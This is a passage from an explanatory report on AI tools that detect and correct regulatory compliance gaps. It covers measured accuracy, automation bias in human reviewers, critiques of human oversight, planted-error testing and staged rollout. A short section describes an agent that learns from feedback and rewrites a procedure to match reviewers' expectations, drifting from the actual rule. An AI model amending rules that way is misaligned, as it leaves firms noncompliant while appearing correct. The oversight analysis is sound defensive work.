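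A search then collects the five passages of regulation most relevant to that obligation. Text search can miss an important provision that is worded differently, so the system also uses a knowledge graph, a map of which provisions amend, replace or refer to one another. In one example, a Basel III amendment changed which assets banks may count towards the reserve they hold for emergencies. Understanding it required an earlier Basel document and an article of EU law. Text search ranked the earlier document seventh, too low to make the list, and did not find the EU article. Following the links in the graph moved the document to second place and added the article.

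Next, the system compares the obligation with the firm's policies. It calculates an alignment score by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measuring how similar these are, and adjusting for differences in naming, such as "credit institution" and "bank". If the best-matching policy clause scores below a threshold, the second model, a version of Meta's LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, decides whether there is a partial gap, a full gap or none. The model also writes a report recommending an action, and another program checks the report's sentences against the cited regulations.

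In the Basel example, the best-matching clause still used the criteria from the earlier document and scored 0.31. The system reported a critical gap, and an analyst confirmed it. A policy on disclosing executives' pay scored 0.78. The system classified it as compliant, and an analyst agreed.

### The detection threshold

*Precision* is the share of flagged gaps that are real, and *recall* is the share of real gaps that the system flags. Guo and colleagues measured both on 423 pairs of obligations and policies, including 85 full gaps, from one financial institution. They compared a threshold of 0.6 with the 0.45 they used in the trial. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their percentages.

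| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for full gaps | 79.8% | 91.2% |
| Precision for full gaps | 83.2% | 72.8% |
| Full gaps found, out of 85 | About 68 | About 78 |
| False reports of a full gap | About 14 | About 29 |

The lower threshold found about ten more gaps and raised about fifteen more false alarms. Guo and colleagues preferred it because a single missed gap badly damaged analysts' confidence in the system. This makes sense when a person reviews every flag, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed gap can lead to a fine. But under automatic execution, each false alarm could become a wrong change. A firm that automated some changes would want a higher threshold for those, even if it kept the lower one for flags that a person reviews.

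The figures for the 0.45 threshold also have two unexplained problems. If the system flags scores below the threshold, lowering the threshold should produce fewer flags, not more. The investment-advice policy described earlier scored 0.52, which is below 0.6 but above 0.45, so the trial setting should have let it pass. The results at 0.45 also imply about 480 labels for the 423 pairs, although each pair should have only one. These problems make the size of the trade-off between missed gaps and false alarms uncertain.

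### What the system misses

Three causes accounted for 85% of the missed gaps that Guo and colleagues examined in this test:

- **Implied obligations (35%).** The text creates a duty without using a word such as "must". For example, a rule that counts five years from the day a customer leaves implies that the firm has to record that day.
- **Chains of cross-references (29%).** The duty only becomes clear after following three or more references to other provisions.
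- **National variations (21%).** A policy may satisfy a European directive but fall short of the law that one country passed to implement it.

The pattern was similar in the trial, where 23 of the 47 gaps found only by manual work involved chains of Basel III amendments and 14 involved implied duties under MiFID II.

The test on 423 pairs was easier than real work in one respect, because it gave the system correctly extracted obligations. On another 150 documents, the system had to extract the obligations itself, and its F1 score, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, fell from 87.7 to 83.4. The most common cause was misjudging where a name or phrase began and ended. For example, if the extraction step cuts off "except where a court case is pending", the later steps will compare the firm's policy with the wrong obligation.

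The system lost little accuracy at a second bank. It scored 84.1 on 87 pairs from this European institution, and 86.3 after the developers adjusted it with 50 examples. But only 18 of these pairs were full gaps, too few to conclude much about its accuracy on the most serious cases.

### The 96% recall estimate

Analysts in the four-month trial confirmed 1,127 of the 1,243 gaps that ComplianceNLP flagged, a precision of 90.7%. The system missed 47 others, so it found 96.0% of the 1,174 known gaps.

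Both figures are better than those from the earlier test. Guo and colleagues say this is because real gaps more often involve explicit wording. Precision may also be higher because analysts fully rechecked fewer and fewer outputs as the trial went on, and a false flag that an analyst accepts without checking counts as a confirmed gap.

The recall figure excludes any gap that both the system and the manual process missed. Guo and colleagues calculate that if manual work catches only 90% of gaps, the system's recall is still 95.6%. This assumes that people are as good at finding the gaps the system misses as the rest. But long chains of references and implied duties are hard for people too, and the experts who labelled the training data agreed least on cross-references. The table shows how the estimate changes if manual work catches a smaller share of the system's misses.

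| Share of the system's misses that manual work catches | Gaps the system missed | System's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 | 96.0% |
| 90% | 52 | 95.6% |
| 50% | 94 | 92.3% |
| 25% | 188 | 85.7% |
| 10% | 470 | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the AI system and human reviewers may share blind spots. They found only a weak correlation (0.18) between the system's confidence and how hard a gap was for people to detect. However, they calculated it from 47 cases, apparently the same 47 that people caught, so it provides little evidence about gaps that nobody caught. A firm could get better evidence by planting gaps in copies of its policies, including some that involve implied duties or long chains of references, and counting how many the system and the reviewers each find.

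In the trial, analysts accepted 90.7% of the flags as real gaps. Guo and colleagues did not score the recommended actions, so the share that would have closed those gaps is unknown. People reviewed every output, so the trial did not test automatic execution either.

### Other tests of gap-finding

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a small study at Erste Bank in Austria that used a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study's prototype checks company loan applications against the bank's lending policy. It looks for places where practice departs from the policy and assumes that the policy itself complies with the law.

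The prototype first extracts rules from the policy's 90 paragraphs so that an expert can correct them before anyone uses them. In five runs, it extracted 37 different rules, 33 of which appeared in every run. These included all 16 that an expert considered critical. The prototype then applied 36 rules to each of 11 real applications, making 396 checks.

The applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, which are permitted departures from policy that staff must document. The prototype marked 11 of them. It identified one of the other two but marked the application as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. It missed the other, a new loan without covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping certain financial ratios), because the file also listed covenants from an earlier loan. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about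 55% to 98%.

The prototype also found exceptions that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. But it tended to flag too much, and Voboril did not count the false alarms because this would have taken too much expert time. Of the 396 checks, 106 ended in a verdict other than "compliant", and an expert examined only a selection. In one of these, the prototype reported that a required analysis of industry risk was missing. The analysis was missing from the documents it had received, but these were not the full set. A reviewer could ask a colleague for the rest, whereas software that acted on the finding might reject a complete application.

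Small models do much worse. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight that can run on an ordinary computer, which would suit firms that don't want to send their policies to an outside supplier. It had the models compare three organisations' security policies with the 93 controls in ISO 27002, an international standard, and checked their answers against certified auditors' verdicts. The best model, Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Four of the eight scored below 60%.

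In one example from Negi and colleagues, the prompt contained extracts from an organisation's policy and the text of a requirement on masking sensitive data. A model reported that the policy covered data masking, when only the requirement mentioned it. An error like this produces no flag, so people who review only flagged gaps would never catch it. The model's stated confidence didn't help either, because in the paper's examples it tended to be high when the verdict was "compliant" and low when it was "non-compliant", whether or not the verdict was right.

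Accuracy also depends on the kind of document and on the instructions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) reports that, in checking ten privacy policies for regulatory compliance, the best language model setup had an F1 score of 89.9% and an older tool had 68.7%. Prompts that stated the legal criteria worked much better than general ones. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) found that models performed worse than expert reviewers on national standards documents with planted errors.

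*RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant at the pharmaceutical company Roche that uses GPT-4 Turbo to answer questions about regulations and internal procedures. The evaluation measured how relevant its answers were and how well the sources supported them, but not how many gaps it would find.

### Choosing a remedy

The right fix depends on exactly what is missing. Suppose two companies both fall short of the accuracy requirements in the EU's AI Act. One has never chosen a way to measure accuracy, while the other measures it before release but doesn't monitor it afterwards. They need different fixes, so a system that reports only "accuracy gap" doesn't give either company enough detail to choose one.

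Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, tested a system that makes this distinction. It reads questionnaires in which organisations describe how their AI systems meet the Act. It looks for phrases that signal one of 20 types of gap, and uses a language model when an answer is ambiguous.

The test covered 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The system being tested found and correctly classified 32 of these and reported about eight others that were wrong, for an F1 score of 0.831. GPT-4o, given the list of types and a few examples, scored 0.533. Both identified the general area of every gap correctly, such as accuracy or logging, so the difference in scores came entirely from how well they identified the specific problem within that area.

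The new system had a perfect score for finding gaps in how long organisations keep logs, but only one AI system in the evaluation had such a gap. The Act sets a minimum of six months, so ordinary code can compare an organisation's retention period with that minimum.

The system ranks remedies from a fixed catalogue that suit the type of gap and the kind of AI system, slightly favouring those that take less effort. About 87% of its top five suggestions were relevant when judged against lists that experts had compiled, compared with 38% of the recommendations a language model wrote without the catalogue. This supports using fixed remedies in a rule set.

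The top five suggestions covered only 28% of the actions on the experts' lists, partly because the experts listed roughly 15 actions per gap, so five suggestions could have covered about a third at most. The more serious problem is that the score doesn't show whether carrying out the five would close the gap. A firm could make relevant fixes, such as updating its documentation and training its staff, and still lack the monitoring that the Act requires.

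The sample is also small. Driouich and colleagues checked their gap types against real questionnaires while developing the system. They do not say whether they kept the test items separate from those questionnaires. If they did not, the results probably overstate how well the system would handle a new organisation's answers.

### Writing a correct change

A change to a procedure has to work in every case it covers, including those its writer did not anticipate. The closest test of this is PolicyBank, in which Choi and colleagues let an agent learn from corrections to a flawed policy. In their customer-service benchmark, the expected answers to some tasks contradict the written policy. They found three such contradictions in the airline policy and one in the retail policy, then wrote 30 new tasks that an agent could complete only if it had understood the correction.

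After each task, a second model reads what the agent did, along with feedback on whether it succeeded and what it should have done. This model can add a note to the agent's memory, revise an existing note or make no change. Each note covers one action, such as cancelling an insured flight, and sets out when it applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do. The agent looks up these notes in later tasks, while the written policy stays the same.

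The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results on the new airline tasks. Choi and colleagues also measured how often the agent succeeded on all four attempts at the same task.

| What the agent had | Success on one attempt | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
| Notes based on pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Notes based on pass or fail and an explanation | 74% | 48% |
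| A clarification written by a person | 90% | 87% |

The agent also improved with Claude Opus 4.5, from 30% to 72% on one attempt, without getting worse at the benchmark's original tasks. But it relied heavily on being told what it should have done. In compliance work, that is often unclear, and a lawyer who can explain it could also write the correction. Choi and colleagues reply that editing the text is easy, and that the agent's value lies in working out which of many clauses is at fault. That is a good reason to let an agent propose corrections, although the fall from 74% to 48% over four attempts is a reason to have someone check them.

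One correction caused a new error. The airline's policy said that travel insurance gave a full refund for cancellations due to health or weather. After feedback on one task that other reasons could also qualify, the notes became more generous and the agent handled the related tasks correctly. On a later task, however, it let an ineligible customer cancel voluntarily. Further feedback led to a narrower note that separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. In a live procedure, the firm would have followed the over-generous version until the second correction. A test based only on the case that prompted the change would have missed the problem, so a firm also needs to rerun cases that the old procedure handled correctly.

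Scoring such a correction requires knowing what the policy should have said, which is less certain than the percentages make it seem. Choi and colleagues write in one place that the insurance covers legitimate unforeseen circumstances, and in another that any reason the customer gives is enough. They treat the benchmark's expected answers as the true policy, but others consider those same answers mistakes.

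*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) argues that changing a rule until it produces the expected answer amends the policy rather than correcting the answer. In its example, a company is deciding how to handle an account suspected of abusing a referral scheme. The original rule picks the outcome with the highest score, which is to take no action. An amended rule gives priority to closing accounts, so the company closes the account on the same facts. Similarly, if a rule shortened a retention period from seven years to five and reviewers kept rejecting deletions at five years out of habit, an agent that learned from their feedback could change the procedure back to seven. The procedure would then match the feedback, but the firm would be breaking the rule.

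Small drafting errors can also change what a rule does. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns company policies into automatic checks on contracts. One check tested whether a contract required information to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", a timing condition that nobody intended, so the system could report that a contract lacked a marking requirement when it had one. In another check, the system answered every question correctly but combined the answers wrongly and raised a false alarm. Experts could fix each fault without rebuilding the system, but they first had to notice that the results were wrong.

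*From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) found, in a few hypothetical cases, that the completeness and consistency of AI-drafted compliance documents varied with the prompt. Careful prompts mattered most for documents without an established format, such as assessments of the risks of processing personal data. Many internal procedures also lack an established format, so careful prompts may matter for them too.

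None of these studies measured how often an AI-written edit to a real firm's procedure leaves the firm compliant. The break-even formula depends on this probability, so a firm would have to estimate it from its own reviewed changes.

### Older models and present systems

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. ComplianceNLP uses LLaMA-3 and compares its system with GPT-4o; both models date from 2024. ComplianceAtlas also compares its system with GPT-4o but does not name the model inside that system. The models in PolicyBank date from late 2025. Even Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in any of these tests, has successors.

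Newer models probably make fewer mistakes when reading complicated text. *EADC* (2026) tested 24 language models on recognising less obvious compliance risks in users' requests, and only the most advanced large ones did well. Comparing procedures with laws is a different task, but it also involves working out what a text implies. A system built today may therefore miss fewer implied duties and long chains of references than ComplianceNLP did.

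Giving a model the right documents can matter as much as using a better model. When Guo and colleagues stopped using the knowledge graph to rank ComplianceNLP's search results, its F1 score for finding gaps fell by 4.6 points. That drop is larger than ComplianceNLP's 3.5-point lead over GPT-4o, a much larger model that used the same text search without the graph.

Even a model that read every document perfectly would make some errors, because it would lack information outside those documents, such as the risk analysis missing from the Erste Bank files or a litigation hold in a register it can't access. Careful reading also doesn't help when the written policy is wrong, as Gemini 3 Pro's 1% success rate on the airline tasks shows. A firm that switches to a newer model should therefore test again, using its own rules and including cases where the right answer depends on something outside the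 documents.

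## How well human reviewers catch errors

Human validation prevents harm only if reviewers notice when a proposed change is wrong. Guo and colleagues report that 34% of the twelve analysts in the ComplianceNLP trial accepted outputs without independently verifying them in the first two weeks. The team then made the system display its confidence in each output and ran weekly exercises in which analysts reviewed deliberate errors. By the third month, the figure had fallen to 12%.

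The trial can't show what caused the improvement, because all the analysts got both measures and there was no comparison group. They also received weekly digests of the system's successes and failures. The figure is slightly puzzling, because 12% of 12 analysts is not a whole number. It may be an average over several weeks.

Full rechecks fell from 78% of outputs to 23% over the four months, which seems to suggest the opposite. Perhaps analysts replaced full rechecks with quick ones, such as reading the cited provision without repeating the comparison. More outputs would then get some checking, but each would get less. Guo and colleagues do not reconcile the two measures.

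### Why overrides fell

The analysts' override rate also fell each month, from 11.4% to 9.1%, 7.2% and finally 6.1%. This could mean that the system made fewer mistakes, that analysts noticed fewer of them, or both. The invented figures below, for 1,000 outputs, show how different situations can produce the same override rate. They leave out correct outputs that analysts wrongly reject.

| | Wrong outputs | Share that analysts catch | Overrides | Errors missed |
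|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 127 | 90% | 114 | 13 |
| Month 4, if the system improved | 68 | 90% | 61 | 7 |
| Month 4, if analysts became less careful | 127 | 48% | 61 | 66 |

The system's measured precision rose from 88.2% to 92.4% over the same months, but this doesn't prove that the system improved, because measured precision also rises when analysts stop rejecting false flags.

Recall is better evidence of whether the system improved, because the manual process provided a separate check. Recall rose from 94.1% to 97.3%, and the developers retrained the system twice during the trial, so it probably did improve. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the regulatory updates may have become easier. Even if the system got better at finding real gaps, its reviewers could have become worse at rejecting false ones.

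### Experiments on automation bias

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in software that advises doctors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the deletion of files under litigation hold. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

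*Automation bias*, an early systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), reports that most research found better overall performance when clinicians used decision software, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. Software can therefore make reviewers more accurate on average but less accurate in the cases where it is wrong, which are the cases that approval is supposed to catch.

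Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI product was simulated, and the review warns against applying the percentages directly to practice.

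*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

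Those averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, reasoning scores fell by about 28 points in the other three. This may still understate the effect on doctors who read the bad advice because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without any advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than their baseline.

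*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a milder result. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI system was right, so it is not the share of AI errors that the experts failed to catch.

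Some of the strongest evidence of automation bias may come from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on an identification task than the general public did.

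Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text, but they did not test how doctors responded to known errors.

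Compliance analysts may resist wrong advice better than online volunteers do because they are experts doing familiar work, although the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were experts too. None of these experiments involved changes to compliance procedures, and their results vary widely, so a firm has to measure how often its own reviewers miss errors rather than use a miss rate from them.

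### How many wrong changes get through

Suppose an AI system proposes 300 changes a month and 9.3% of them, about 28, are wrong. The 9.3% is the share of ComplianceNLP's flags that analysts rejected. Using it here assumes that every false flag leads to a wrong change and every real gap gets a sound fix. The table compares two teams of reviewers, neither of which rejects any correct changes.

| | Reviewers miss 20% | Reviewers miss 80% |
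|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes caught | 22 | 6 |
| Wrong changes let through | 6 | 22 |
| Share of all proposals approved | 93% | 98% |
| Share of approved changes that are wrong | 2.0% | 7.6% |

Over a year, the careful team lets through about 67 wrong changes and the careless team about 268. The careless team only reduces the error rate from 9.3% to 7.6%. It approves more changes and probably works faster, so a manager who looked only at approval rates and turnaround times would prefer it.

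A more accurate AI system can prevent as many errors as more careful reviewers can. If only 2% of the 300 proposals were wrong, even the careless team would let through five a month, slightly fewer than the careful team does now. But reviewers might then become less careful, because with 12 analysts, each would see a wrong proposal only about once every two months. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. Some of the benefit of a better system may therefore be lost.

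### Green's case against relying on oversight

Some critics think requiring human review can do more harm than having none. Green (2021) makes the best-known version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, though he thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere.

Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Reviewers can therefore fail by trusting a system too much or by rejecting good advice.

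He then argues that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. Officials who would not let an algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a person has the final say. When something goes wrong, they can blame that person. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

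The same could happen in the retention example. Suppose the firm knows that its AI system has no access to litigation holds, but lets it propose deletions because a compliance officer approves each one. The officer has five minutes per proposal and no access to the hold register. If she approves the deletion of records under a hold, the firm loses the evidence and can blame her, while the managers who chose the arrangement escape scrutiny.

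Green also rejects the idea that frequent overrides prove oversight is working. Some official guidance treats a decision as effectively automated if people almost always agree with the machine. Green argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides, its owners should improve it or stop using it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) are less pessimistic. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they call the evidence on reviewers mixed and cite studies in which operators did identify a system's errors. Green himself cites a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

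How well reviewers catch errors also depends on the task. Green says that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, but many of his examples involve predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer can check a deletion list against the hold register in minutes. Green's objection is stronger when a reviewer must decide whether a new paragraph satisfies a vaguely worded law.

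Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the individual reviewer as one of several layers of oversight. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others watch the system's performance over weeks and redesign it, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. This is a good answer to the complaint that reviewers miss errors, because the other layers can catch some of them, but it doesn't help a firm that has only the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues also share Green's worry that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control.

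Pan makes a different case for approval in The Business Times, arguing that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there. That is reasonable if the approver could have intervened. If not, the approver's main function is to take the blame, which is the arrangement Green objects to.

Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. He would allow mainly automatic decisions where little discretion is needed and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. A firm could apply the same standard by testing its reviewers on proposals with known errors before the AI system goes live.

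### What helps reviewers

Proposed changes should be easy to check. Reviewers should see the text of the rule, the old and new wording side by side, and the records the change will affect. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent. In a systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias typically in tasks where checking the answer was complicated. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting a proposed change should therefore take no more clicks or paperwork than approving it.

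An AI explanation is a poor substitute for the source text. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that cites a specific clause is more useful than a persuasive paragraph because the reviewer can look up the clause.

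Neither the source text nor an explanation would reveal the litigation holds in the retention example, so the screen should also list the records the system did not consult. A reviewer would learn more from "Hold register: not checked" than from any account of how the system interpreted the five-year limit.

Reviewers can write down what they think should change before they see the AI system's proposal. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, and both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite studies in which it helped. It doesn't always work, though. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones.

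Making analysts do the whole task first would also use up the time that the system saves. A firm could reserve this for its most dangerous changes, or ask reviewers a narrower question. For example, before seeing the deletion job, the reviewer could list the kinds of file that the firm must not delete.

Showing reviewers when to be suspicious has the best evidence of any of these measures. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).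 The trial tested both signals together, so it's unclear which one helped.

A traffic light can also mislead if all three models lack the same information, such as the hold register.

Another option is to hide the AI system's advice when the system is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians in which this reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In compliance work, a false negative would be a real gap that the reviewer dismisses.

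A daily limit on approvals is sensible, though the research doesn't establish what the limit should be. Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to the mental load of the decision and suggest reducing that load. They found the bias even in people doing a single task, so relieving reviewers of other duties may not be enough if each proposal is hard to follow. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

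Rotating reviewers may help, but the case for it is mostly an inference from the findings on tiredness and on trust in reliable systems. Someone new to a task may be more alert than a colleague who has seen the system get 200 changes right. But the new reviewer may not know which branch manager to call, or that the firm moved its hold register last spring. Rotating among people who know the same procedures avoids some of this loss of knowledge.

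Adding a second person does not reliably reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulator study in which crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Participants did better when researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. In another simulator study, making people responsible for accuracy also reduced the bias. However, Green cites research showing that it persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

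### Planting known errors

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by slipping proposals it knows to be wrong into the normal queue. If it plants 50 over several months and reviewers reject 40, they have caught 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If it plants only ten and they reject eight, the interval is about 44% to 97%, too wide to distinguish good reviewers from mediocre ones.

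The catch rate on planted errors also shows why overrides have fallen. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and reject 22 real ones in a month, there were probably about 28 real errors, and reviewers missed six. If overrides later halve while the catch rate stays at 80%, the AI system has improved, but if the catch rate has halved too, the reviewers have become less careful. The firm can also use the measured miss rate to set thresholds for review.

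These estimates will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Mistakes the firm has actually made are a good source, as long as the reviewers don't recognise them. Some of the planted proposals should look right but be wrong because of a fact held elsewhere, like the forty files under litigation hold. The firm should report results separately for each kind of error, since reviewers could catch 80% on average but only 10% of the most dangerous kind.

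Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. Guo and colleagues used planted errors in weekly exercises, where analysts were presumably on the alert, and they do not report what share the analysts caught. The firm also has to make sure that a planted change can't run if someone approves it. The rule set can enforce this by blocking the ID numbers of planted proposals, and reviewers should not be able to see those numbers.

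### Authority, time and knowledge

An attentive reviewer still needs the means to stop a wrong change. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, and a firm can check whether its oversight of the deletion job meets each one.

*Causal power* means the reviewer can affect the outcome. She must be able to reject the job or suspend it while she investigates, and the job must not run by default if she hasn't answered by the deadline. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A right to refuse that managers always overrule is similar.

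*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. For the deletion job, this includes knowing the rule's exceptions, what the hold register contains and whom to ask about threatened lawsuits. The reviewer also needs to know which records the language model can't access, though she doesn't need to understand how the model works.

*Self-control* covers the ability to decide freely and to keep paying attention. A short deadline can limit that freedom. If the legal department usually takes a day to answer a question, a reviewer who must decide within an hour can't act on her doubts except by rejecting the change. Sterz and colleagues also point out that a job can be so uneventful that a normal person can't help losing concentration.

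*Fitting intentions* means the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A firm can weaken this motive by paying bonuses for clearing the queue, or by treating each rejection as a delay that the reviewer must justify.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible for the outcome. A firm that hasn't provided them can't fairly hold the reviewer responsible for approving a wrong change. If her manager decides how long she has to review a change, which records she can open and whether her refusals stand, the firm should name the manager as the approver.

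## Finding and reversing a wrong change

Some wrong changes get past reviewers, and others run without review. Either way, the damage depends on how soon someone notices the error and how much of the change the firm can undo. Ordinary software updates raise the same problem, and two failed updates are unusually well documented.

### Two failed software updates

Knight Capital's losses in August 2012 began with the incomplete installation described earlier, which left an old trading function on one of eight servers. Knight had installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the New York Stock Exchange programme it was written for did not open until 1 August, so the early stages apparently involved no live orders that could have revealed the error.

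When the market opened that day, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. According to the SEC's order, the monitoring screen didn't display limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for halting the order router, so the router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because those servers then began running the old function too.

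After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, and the SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement.

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 started with a mismatch in its security software, which looks for signs of an attack using frequently updated detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version released that February introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests didn't expose the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard there, so they worked.

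One of the new rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value in the last field. An automatic validator passed the rule because the validator was also built to expect 21 values from the software. Windows computers that received the rule tried to read a value that did not exist, and crashed. More than 8 million of them got stuck restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The root-cause report does not estimate the financial loss.

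CrowdStrike describes the faulty file as configuration data, not code. A retention period or a list of who may open a record is also configuration data, and a firm may be tempted to test it less thoroughly than a new program. The case also shows the risk of relying on a record of successful changes. The earlier rules did not test whether the 21st field worked, because none of them used it.

### Dry runs and staged release

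In a *dry run*, software applies a proposed change to copies of past cases and lists what it would have done. This catches errors that affect those cases, if someone can recognise a wrong result. In the retention example, that person would need to compare the list of files with the hold register as well as the five-year rule.

CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 cases, all with the wildcard. More cases with the wildcard would also have missed the fault. A compliance test has the same weakness if its expected answers rely on the AI system's interpretation of the rule. Suppose the system counts five years from the day a customer joined instead of the day the customer left. If the expected answers also count from the joining date, the dry run will pass even though the change would delete thousands of records too early. A lawyer should therefore work out the expected answers from the rule,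 without seeing the proposed change.

A dry run also can't reproduce everything that happens in live use. Naresh Raheja, a former official of an American banking regulator, points out in The News' *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* that deployed AI agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal.

*Staged release* limits this risk by applying the change to a small part of the business first. It would have suited CrowdStrike because the crashes were immediate and obvious. If the company had sent the new rule to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, about 80,000 might have crashed instead of more than 8 million. CrowdStrike has since started releasing each rule to successively larger groups, waiting after each one.

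A stage has to be large enough to include the cases that go wrong. In the retention example, one file in 300 is under a litigation hold, so a first stage would need about 870 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of including one. A firm that started with its quietest branch, which had no litigation, could delete every file there without discovering the problem.

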